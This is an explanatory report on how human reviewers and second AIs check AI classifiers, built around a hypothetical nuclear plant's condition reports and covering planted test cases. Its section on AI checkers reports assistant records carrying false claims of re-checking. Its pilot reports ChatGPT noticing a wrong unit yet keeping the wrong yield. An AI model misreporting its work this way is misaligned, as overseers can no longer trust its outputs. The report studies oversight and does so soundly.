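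In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Such lapses can resemble a stricter criterion, because a person who answers "harmless" without looking produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms. However, lapses should also reduce d′. If the invented reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms let a quarter of the reports through unread, the rates would fall to 60% and 15%, and d′ would drop from 1.68 to 1.29. If the reviewer had only become more reluctant to flag reports, d′ would stay close to 1.68.

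An AI aid changes how rare serious cases seem, because they are far more common among flagged reports than among unflagged ones. A reviewer should therefore find it easier to believe that a flagged report is serious and harder to believe that an unflagged one is. Experiments with mammograms fit this. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that when cancers were rare, correct computer prompts reduced misses, but people were more likely to get a cancer wrong if it lay outside the area the computer had marked. In a more recent experiment, people missed fewer cancers when the computer gave a definite message and only warned of possible cancers, rather than also labelling other images as cancer-free. Labelling every unflagged report "not serious" may therefore do more harm than leaving the field blank.

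### Overriding an AI that is right

Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and extra patient information for others. The patient information improved their performance. The AI predictions made no difference on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and misjudged how much they added to what the radiologists already knew. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' online fact-checking experiment also underused the AI, but they were members of the public rather than professionals.

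Under-use does more harm as the AI improves. In another invented example, a reviewer checks 10,000 AI answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones.

| Accuracy of AI alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| 97% | 180 | 485 | 94.0% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows. With the weaker AI, 57% of the overrides are right, so the review raises accuracy. The stronger AI makes fewer errors, so the reviewer has fewer to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change. Only 27% of the overrides are then right, and the review lowers accuracy by three percentage points. When there are two classes, an override raises accuracy on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

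A plant might accept the loss of accuracy. If the 180 corrections were serious reports that the AI had called harmless, and the 485 mistakes only sent harmless reports for another look, the review would be well worthwhile at the costs used earlier. If the reviewer had instead dismissed serious reports as harmless when the AI had correctly flagged them, the same 94% would be unacceptable. Counting overrides is therefore of little use without recording their direction.

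Some people reject advice because of how accepting it would look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers answered questions and then saw recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. No worker was more accurate than the AI at first, but all of them improved after seeing its recommendations, and some scored above 85%. About a quarter fewer workers reached that level when others could see how much they had relied on the AI. Something similar might happen on a screening committee, where members who always agree with the software may worry that they look unnecessary.

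### When a person and an AI do better together

Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, summarises this analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The losses were in decision-making tasks, which include classification. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person typically lowered its performance.

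This is a problem for human review, because organisations are most likely to adopt an AI that does better than their staff. But the pattern doesn't always hold. The analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In the knee study, the AI was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians 87.2%, but together they were right 96.4% of the time. Even clinicians without specialist training went from 79.0% alone to 95.5% with the AI.

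One likely reason is that the clinicians and the AI made different mistakes. The clinicians working alone were right about 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong. They also had the patient's history and physical examination results, while the AI had learned from scans.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines mathematically how much it matters whether a person and an AI have separate information. Suppose a report is equally likely to be serious or harmless before anyone reads it, and the reviewer's reading and the AI's answer each put the chance that it is harmless at 80%. If they used entirely separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 94%. If they both relied on the same sentence, it would still be 80%, because the AI has added nothing. A reviewer who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will count that sentence twice and become too confident.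 Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI too little weight. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct both errors, it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help.

In the model, people who double-count in this way still always benefit from the AI when little of its information overlaps with theirs. At intermediate levels of overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, while a sufficiently capable one improves them despite the double-counting. Screening software shares much of its information with the plant's committee, so showing its answer to screeners is likely to help less than the knee study might suggest, unless the software also uses information they don't have in front of them, such as the equipment's repair history.

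## Review procedures that catch more errors

A screener and software trained on screeners' decisions get much the same evidence from a condition report. The software's answer therefore adds little information, but it can still change the screener's mind. One remedy is to hide the answer until the screener has recorded a judgement. This and most other ways of improving review take staff time, and there is little evidence that some popular ones work.

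### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Public agencies often show an official the AI's assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to modify it. RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, works this way. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) simulated this arrangement with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A pretend AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement, while the other group judged each case first.

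| | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement right in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Right when confirming or modifying the wrong answer | 43% | 34% |

Judging before seeing the AI's answer protected people from a wrong answer but also left them without the help of a right one. Most of the protection disappeared once they saw the wrong answer, since the gap between 43% and 34% could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment. Most of the others who erred chose "medium", so the AI seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them.

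An organisation can keep the benefit by saving the reviewer's first judgement where the reviewer can't overwrite it. Software then compares it with the AI's answer, and a third person settles any disagreement. A correct AI still provides some help, because its answer will differ from a reviewer's mistaken one. The reviewer has to read every case in full, and the third person has to spend time on the disagreements.

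### A second reader who cannot see the first result

The best evidence on second readers comes from breast screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. For about a third of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second asked for tests about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. So seeing that a colleague had found nothing didn't seem to make second readers less likely to object, though seeing the same result from an AI might.

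Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader made no clear difference to how many cancers the programme found. A slightly higher share of the women called back had cancer when the decision was hidden (22.1% against 20.6%), but this was not a randomised trial. First readers also called back fewer women when the second reader was blinded. The second reader's decision cannot have influenced them, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

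A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could, but biopsies of healthy women were also more common with blind reading. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements.

The rule for handling disagreements between readers strongly affects how many errors a review catches. Suppose two readers each catch 90% of serious reports and wrongly object to 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one objection is enough to flag a report, the pair catches 99% of serious reports and wrongly flags about 10% of harmless ones. If both readers must object, the pair catches 81% of serious reports and wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless ones.

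| Rule | Serious reports caught | Harmless reports acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either reader objects | 99% | 9.8% |
| Act only if both object | 81% | 0.3% |
| An equally good third person settles disagreements | 97% | 0.7% |

The third reader does well on both measures but gets more work when the first two read independently, because they disagree more often. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement between Scottish readers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pair scoring 0.8 would send the third reader 36 fewer cases per 1,000 than a pair scoring 0.4. Second readers, who could choose to look at the first opinion, also agreed more with colleagues more experienced than themselves. A plant should probably hide both the first reader's name and answer from the second reader.

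### One reader for low-risk cases, two for high-risk ones

Reading every mammogram twice is expensive, so Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether an AI could choose which ones need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

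| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced after screening | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading than if every mammogram had been read twice. That is an average of 1.12 readings per mammogram, so about 12% of mammograms must have gone to a second reader.

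The trial mainly tested whether cancers found within about two years of a negative result would become more common with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI method therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not prove that it reduces these cancers.

The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Although screening with AI found 76 more, only 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The trial introduced the sorting and the marking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial is also poor evidence for letting software close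 cases alone.

An environmental agency that copied this method would have trouble checking whether it worked. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because they usually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, but many missed leaks and violations never come to light. The agency would see its reading fall by 44% but would have no counts of missed cases to compare, like the 82 and 93 missed cancers in the Swedish study. It would have to search for misses itself among the cases that only one person had read.

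### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort and leaves the rest of their job unchanged. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026), of the University of Deusto in Spain, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A pretend AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of the same kind.

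In the first experiment, 175 students were each told one of three things: that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the samples the AI got wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if they heard "20% wrong", 20% if they heard "80% correct", and 29% if they heard nothing. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the students who heard nothing, and only in the second half of the work with the AI.

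The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Errors on the same kind of sample fell from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without the AI.

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the AI was on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
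| After it was switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

This time, the warning barely helped while people were using the AI. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people without AI. Across all 60 samples, both AI groups were wrong about 6% of the time and the unaided group about 3%. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off, when only the unwarned participants still did reliably worse than the unaided group.

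Both AI groups knew that the AI made mistakes. On average, they estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they often failed to reject the particular answers that were wrong. A more useful warning might name the kind of case the AI gets wrong, if the organisation knows it.

The task was easy enough for people to outperform the AI, so ignoring the AI would have been the best policy. Where the AI is better than its reviewers, a warning that made them distrust it in general could do harm.

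Wording may matter for condition reports too. In the 10,000-report example, a plant could tell screeners that 99.9% of the "not serious" labels are right, or that about ten of the 8,830 reports with that label are serious. Both are true, but the second gives screeners a reason to look for the serious reports.

### Explaining the AI's answer

Explaining an AI's recommendation could expose bad reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people online, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. All of them received AI recommendations, and about half also saw how the car's features had influenced each one. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was wrong half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two classes.

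On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 cases and corrected a wrong answer in 0.6. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were linked to abandoning right answers more often. Apart from these beliefs, perceived transparency was linked to fewer such mistakes, but not by enough to offset the other two effects.

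This account of how explanations can backfire is plausible, but the evidence that they did is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured beliefs with a questionnaire after the task. The correlation between receiving explanations and abandoning right answers was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance with 200 people.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong AI suggestions misled people in a tutoring task whether they came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With labels alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and members of the public on 76%. Explanations also made no clear difference for the hospital clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions. Organisations therefore have little reason to rely on explanations to catch errors. Highlighting the sentence behind a score might save reading time, but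 it could draw attention away from the rest of the report.

### Written reasons and smaller caseloads

Many systems ask for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker. In Agudo and colleagues' copy of RisCanvi, confirming the AI's answer took one click, while modifying it opened another list. Matschak and colleagues propose that people should also have to justify accepting the AI's answer when it changes their own. They did not test this, but they cite research in which people thought more carefully when they expected to explain a judgement.

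If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, 10,000 reasons a year add about 83 hours of work. Reviewers may also start pasting the same phrase into every case. Asking them to mark the sentence that decided the case would make pasting harder and give a third person something to check.

A lower caseload gives reviewers more time for each case, but research offers little guidance on how low to set it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were design workshops, so they did not measure how many errors participants would catch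 with a lighter load.

A caseload can also be too small. England's screening programme requires readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, presumably to maintain their skill. A plant could time careful readings of its own reports and use those times to set its caseload limit. If it then has too few staff to read the whole queue, it should record which reports nobody read rather than have people approve them in 15 seconds each.

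### Authority to overturn the AI

Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A reviewer who finds a serious report needs to be able to stop the software from closing it. Faas and colleagues also cite the need for reviewers to know enough to recognise the problem, be in a fit state to work, and be motivated to do the job properly if oversight is to be effective.

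People with the authority to override an AI can still be wrong when they do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to add an error as to remove one.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which only some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Those judges seemed to make better use of details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. The sample was small, so the finding is only suggestive.

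A clear checklist may also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court filings against a set of requirements with an AI's help. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them.

Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a plant can make reports harder to dismiss than to keep open. It can let one person stop a report from being closed automatically, but require two to dismiss a report that the AI flagged. This makes misses less likely but creates more work and more false alarms.

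### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can check the first for much less than a human reviewer costs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as checkers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The restaurant either met them all or failed one, and the checker also received customer reviews that revealed any error.

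The researchers varied the record of how the assistant had supposedly reached its answer. Some recommendations had no record, while others had a short summary, a detailed account of each check, or a detailed account with an added claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. They analysed 4,551 judgements.

The models caught at least 99% of wrong recommendations with every type of record, including the elaborate ones. However, three of the five models rejected more of the correct recommendations when the records were elaborate.

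| Correct recommendations rejected | No record | Most elaborate record | Most elaborate record, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

In the last column, each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Without labels, the models cited difficulty matching reviews to restaurants in about 60% of their wrongful rejections. With labels, these three models no longer gave that reason, but they still rejected more correct work as the records grew longer. The rate at which two Claude models from Anthropic rejected correct work rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels.

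Confidence scores would not have helped much in catching errors by Qwen, the worst model. Its self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 items, half of them wrong, a detailed record with unlabelled evidence prevented seven misses but added 105 false alarms across all five models. It was therefore worthwhile only if a miss was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Errors are much rarer among the 8,830 unflagged condition reports, where harmless reports outnumber serious ones by 882 to 1. If the checker's rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 13,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the detailed record. Giving the checker a short record with clearly labelled evidence seems safer.

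Every error in this experiment was visible in the reviews, so the results don't show whether a second AI would find a hidden one. Two models trained on the same screeners' decisions share the screeners' mistakes and the gaps in the reports, so they may well overlook the same problems. Language models also tend to rate their own outputs more highly, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite.

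Suppose a second classifier also catches 95% of serious reports. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would find nine or ten of the ten serious reports that the first missed. It might find only two if those ten are vaguely worded and both models tend to misclassify vague reports. Its overall recall could be 95% in either case, so a plant should test it on reports that the first model is known to have missed. The second classifier is more likely to find them if it uses information that the first doesn't, such as repair history, or was trained on later equipment failures instead of screeners' decisions.

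### A procedure for the 10,000 reports

The classifier first scores all 10,000 reports and flags 1,170. The software then mixes the flagged and unflagged reports into one queue and hides the AI's answers, so readers can't guess an answer from the group a report came from.

| Who | What they see | What they do | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | The report only | Records "serious" or "not serious" and marks the sentence that decided it | 10,000 |
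| Second reader | The report only | Does the same for every report the AI flagged | 1,170 |
| Third person | The report and the marked sentences, without names or the AI's answer | Makes the final decision on disagreements | 577 |

An unflagged report is closed if its reader calls it "not serious" and goes to the third person if the reader calls it "serious". If both readers of a flagged report call it "serious", an investigation starts. If both call it "not serious", the report is closed, and if they disagree, it goes to the third person. The final decision replaces the AI's label everywhere so that nobody acts on the old one.

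The total of 577 is based on the earlier assumptions that each person catches 90% of serious reports, objects to 5% of harmless ones and makes mistakes independently of the others. It consists of 450 unflagged reports that readers object to and 127 flagged ones that they disagree on. The workload figures below are also based on an assumed five minutes for each reading and 15 minutes for each decision by the third person.

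In a version that requires less human review, a second AI searches the unflagged reports and sends people only the ones it picks out. In the table, the second AI is assumed to find five of the ten serious reports and also pick out 10% of the harmless ones.

| Procedure | Hours a year | Serious reports acted on | Harmless reports acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks flagged reports | 98 | 171 | 49 |
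| One person reads every report | 833 | 180 | 490 |
| Cheaper version, with a second AI | 313 | 189 | 9 |
| Full procedure | 1,075 | 193 | 29 |

Compared with having one person check flagged reports, the full procedure takes about 980 more hours, or roughly half a full-time job, and finds 22 more serious reports. The shorter version finds 18 of those 22 with about 215 extra hours, because most of the gain comes from having two people read each flagged report and a third settle disagreements.

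The cheaper version takes about 12 hours, or $1,200 at $100 an hour, for each extra serious report it catches, so it is worth the money whether a miss costs $2,400 or $1,000,000. Going from the cheaper version to the full one takes about 190 hours, or $19,000, for each further serious report caught. That is easy to justify if a miss costs $1,000,000 but not if it costs $2,400.

These results depend on readers being as good as assumed. If the AI's ten misses are also hard for people and first readers notice only four of them, the full procedure finds about 188 serious reports instead of 193. A plant can check the 90% figure by mixing cases with known answers into the same queue.

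## Testing reviewers with planted cases

A planted case is a case slipped into a reviewer's normal work whose answer the organisation already knows. To test how well reviewers check an AI, the organisation plants cases with wrong labels, such as a report of a failing valve marked "not serious". The catch rate is the share of these cases that reviewers correct.

Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for testing with planted cases. In a medical experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors found the drafts safe.

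### What 30 catches out of 40 mean

Suppose a nuclear plant puts 40 wrongly labelled reports into the queue and the screeners correct 30 of them. The catch rate is 75%, but another 40 reports might have given a different figure by chance. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

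| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% |
| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |
| 400 | 300 | 71–79% |

Suppose the AI mislabels 200 of 10,000 reports, or 2%. If reviewers catch 75% of these errors, 50 remain, or 0.5% of all reports. Given the interval around the catch rate, the number remaining could be from about 28 to 80.

Suppose an AI mislabels 2% of cases and screeners catch 75% of planted errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and people review every label, 0.5% of labels stay wrong. If screeners catch only half of the real errors, 1% stay wrong. If they catch 75% but review only half of the labels, chosen at random, 1.25% stay wrong.

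Screeners can also change correct labels to wrong ones. If they overturn just 1% of the 9,800 correct labels, they add 98 errors, nearly twice as many as the 50 they failed to catch. The plant should therefore include some correctly labelled reports among its test cases and count how often screeners overturn those labels.

It should also count each kind of error separately. The 30 catches might be 19 of 20 false alarms and 11 of 20 misses. The catch rate for misses, which matter most, would then be 55%, with an interval from 34% to 74%.

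### Planted weapons in airport scanners

Airports have used planted cases on a large scale for many years. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback messages screeners get when they find a planted item, miss one, or raise an alarm when there was no planted item. A screener who finds a planted item then checks the same bag again without it, so the test doesn't replace the real check.

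The largest study of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025). They analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software was set to add an image to 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 planted images every six months.

A test needs enough images to distinguish skilled screeners from lucky ones. Its reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period.

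If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 40 images instead of 100, k is 0.4 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.48, so luck would account for more than half of the variation in screeners' scores. A nuclear plant with six screeners would need 600 planted reports to give each of them 100, so it should use its 40 reports to score the whole committee rather than rank its members. Even airports may judge screeners on too few images. US screeners who fall below a target in a single month must take extra training, but a month's images at the European airport's rate would give a reliability below 0.6.

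Screeners may catch a smaller share of real weapons than of planted images. Buser and colleagues compared TIP results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower share than with planted images. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. TIP is therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or one year with the next, than for estimating how many real weapons get through. In the earlier example of 200 wrong labels, if reviewers caught 90% of planted errors but 79% of real ones, an estimate based on the planted cases would be that 20 wrong labels remained, when the true number was 42.

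### How planting changes behaviour

Airports plant images of weapons partly to change how screeners work. People tend to miss rare targets, and the planted images make targets more common and give screeners feedback they rarely get from real threats.

At the European airport, the share of planted images that screeners caught rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled through training and experience, but they may also have learned to recognise the images. A screener who worked there throughout would have seen about 2,760 planted images, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Without a comparison group that saw no planted images, the study cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to real weapons.

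Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that an alarm was not for a planted item may assume the bag is safe, when it could hold a real weapon. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats. Telling people they were right after every harmless case could also do harm, since such feedback strengthened the rare-target effect in laboratory experiments.

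Most TIP research concerns people who search for weapons themselves, but the method also suits people who check a machine's decisions. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration with the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically while screeners decide which alarms are harmless. Images planted among the alarms test only how well people confirm alarms. To test whether people catch what the machine misses, an organisation also has to plant serious cases among those the machine cleared.

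### Building cases that reviewers don't recognise

Reviewers may work more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested, a concern that *Blind testing in firearms* raises about forensic examiners. Planted cases avoid this only if they look like ordinary ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About a third looked wrong, for example because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a purse, where nobody would hide it. Such flaws affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners might learn to search for these flaws instead of weapons.

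*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) gives an unusually detailed account of how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence for the city's police, hides planted cases. A separate quality team invents a suspect, an address and an offence, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room under a real officer's name. The team tells the officer about the test in case an analyst calls with questions. The laboratory's software shows only the quality team which cases are tests. By 2018, the center aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's work.

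Analysts recognised 51 of the first 901 completed planted cases as tests. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that they had almost identical drug samples. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a planted case and charges $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain how they recognised the case, which helps the quality team disguise the next one. But the reward also made analysts more alert to tests.

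All 901 results counted as satisfactory, even though reviews of the completed cases found two lapses. One analyst had retrieved only some of the text messages on a phone, and in a drug case both a supervisor and an analyst had overlooked a request to look for fingerprints. A planted case needs a scoring rule that covers everything the reviewer should do. It also needs a correct reference answer. When one analyst unexpectedly found methamphetamine in a cocaine sample, the quality team discovered that it had contaminated the sample.

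A nuclear plant could build its planted cases from old reports, with new dates and equipment numbers. If it uses only errors that screeners once caught, the test will be too easy, so it should include reports whose importance became clear only when equipment failed. The plant could run the classifier on each rewritten report and keep those it gets wrong, which would provide realistic wrong labels with their usual confidence scores. Someone outside the committee should settle the right answers before any case enters the queue.

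The plant should score separately any cases that screeners recognised as tests. If they caught 30 of the 40 cases, including five they recognised, the catch rate on the others is 25 out of 35, or 71%. The plant should then show screeners what they missed and why, and retire cases they have seen. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing easy images once the average score approaches 90%. Removing every case that people miss would raise the score without improving the review, so the plant should remove a hard case only if it is unrealistic or its answer is doubtful.

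### Changing one fact

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing an AI's judgement. The tester verifies a case, makes a copy with one fact altered, and gives each version to the AI in a fresh conversation. Because everything else stays the same, the altered fact probably explains any difference in the responses. The unaltered case shows whether the AI also objects to sound work.

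In a pilot, Lavinda gave ChatGPT a set of chemistry results she had prepared and five altered versions. It noticed three of the five errors at first, and all five after it was told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. One error changed 2.75 millilitres of a chemical to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted this and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later noticed the wrong unit but kept the same yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. Tests therefore need to score finding an error and correcting it separately.

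The pilot demonstrates the method but gives only a rough estimate of the AI's catch rate. The AI caught three of five planted cases, which gives a 95% interval from 23% to 88%, and three of the five versions changed more than the one intended detail. Most of the protocol's seven steps can still be used to test human reviewers.

| Step in the protocol | With human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Establish the answer independently | Same |
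| Keep a verified original | Same; use it to count objections to sound cases |
| Introduce one known change | Same, but give the two versions to different people |
| Compare a neutral request with an explicit request to find errors | Compare the normal queue with an announced test, using different cases |
| Recalculate quantities from the inputs | Same, where the case involves a calculation |
| Locate the error with quoted evidence | Have reviewers mark the sentence that decided the case |
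| Record the access conditions and time | Record the date, workload and software version |

The differences arise because a screener who sees both versions will notice the change, whereas an AI in a fresh conversation has no memory of the original. Asking screeners "are you sure?" would also reveal the test. The fourth step is still worth adapting. If screeners catch 90% of errors in an announced test but 60% in the normal queue, they know how to recognise the errors, and the plant should look at their workload or attention before it pays for more training.

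### Few tests in environmental and industrial review

Few published tests of this kind exist outside airports, laboratories and medicine. None seems to have planted wrong AI labels in a nuclear plant's ordinary queue of condition reports. The blind test at the Ringhals nuclear plant qualified the AI and the analysts before they started work, but did not test them during it.

The closest environmental example is *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*. During 2025, researchers released measured amounts of methane while satellites passed over. Fifteen teams analysed the images and had to report each quarter's results before learning the true amounts. One team, the UN's methane alert service, used its normal process of AI detection followed by an analyst's review.

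This tests the AI and the analyst together, with real gas and a known answer. But the teams knew where the release site was. In daily work, an analyst must notice a plume among thousands of flags worldwide, so results from a known site probably overstate how many plumes the service would catch. The UN could get closer to daily conditions by adding simulated plumes to images of other sites, although these might have the same telltale flaws as planted guns.

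### Base rates, staff time and escaped cases

Planting serious cases makes them more common among the reports that screeners see. The 8,830 unflagged reports in the earlier example include ten serious ones, or 0.11%. Adding 40 more raises the share to 0.56%, about five times as high, and screeners who notice this may search harder than usual. If they do, that is good for safety, but the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. A facility that tests its screeners for a month and then stops cannot assume that they will keep catching 75%.

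In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI check figures in business briefs that another AI had drafted. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People may not respond so sharply to the error rate they expect, but the result is a reason to plant a few cases throughout the year instead of many at once.

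Preparing the cases takes more time than reviewing them. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. For a nuclear plant, 40 planted reports a year would take about 23 hours if each takes half an hour to prepare and five minutes to read. Houston's 5% rate would mean 500 reports and about 290 hours, which is hard to justify when one person could read all 10,000 reports in 833 hours. It seems sensible to start with 40 and add more if the interval is too wide to support a decision.

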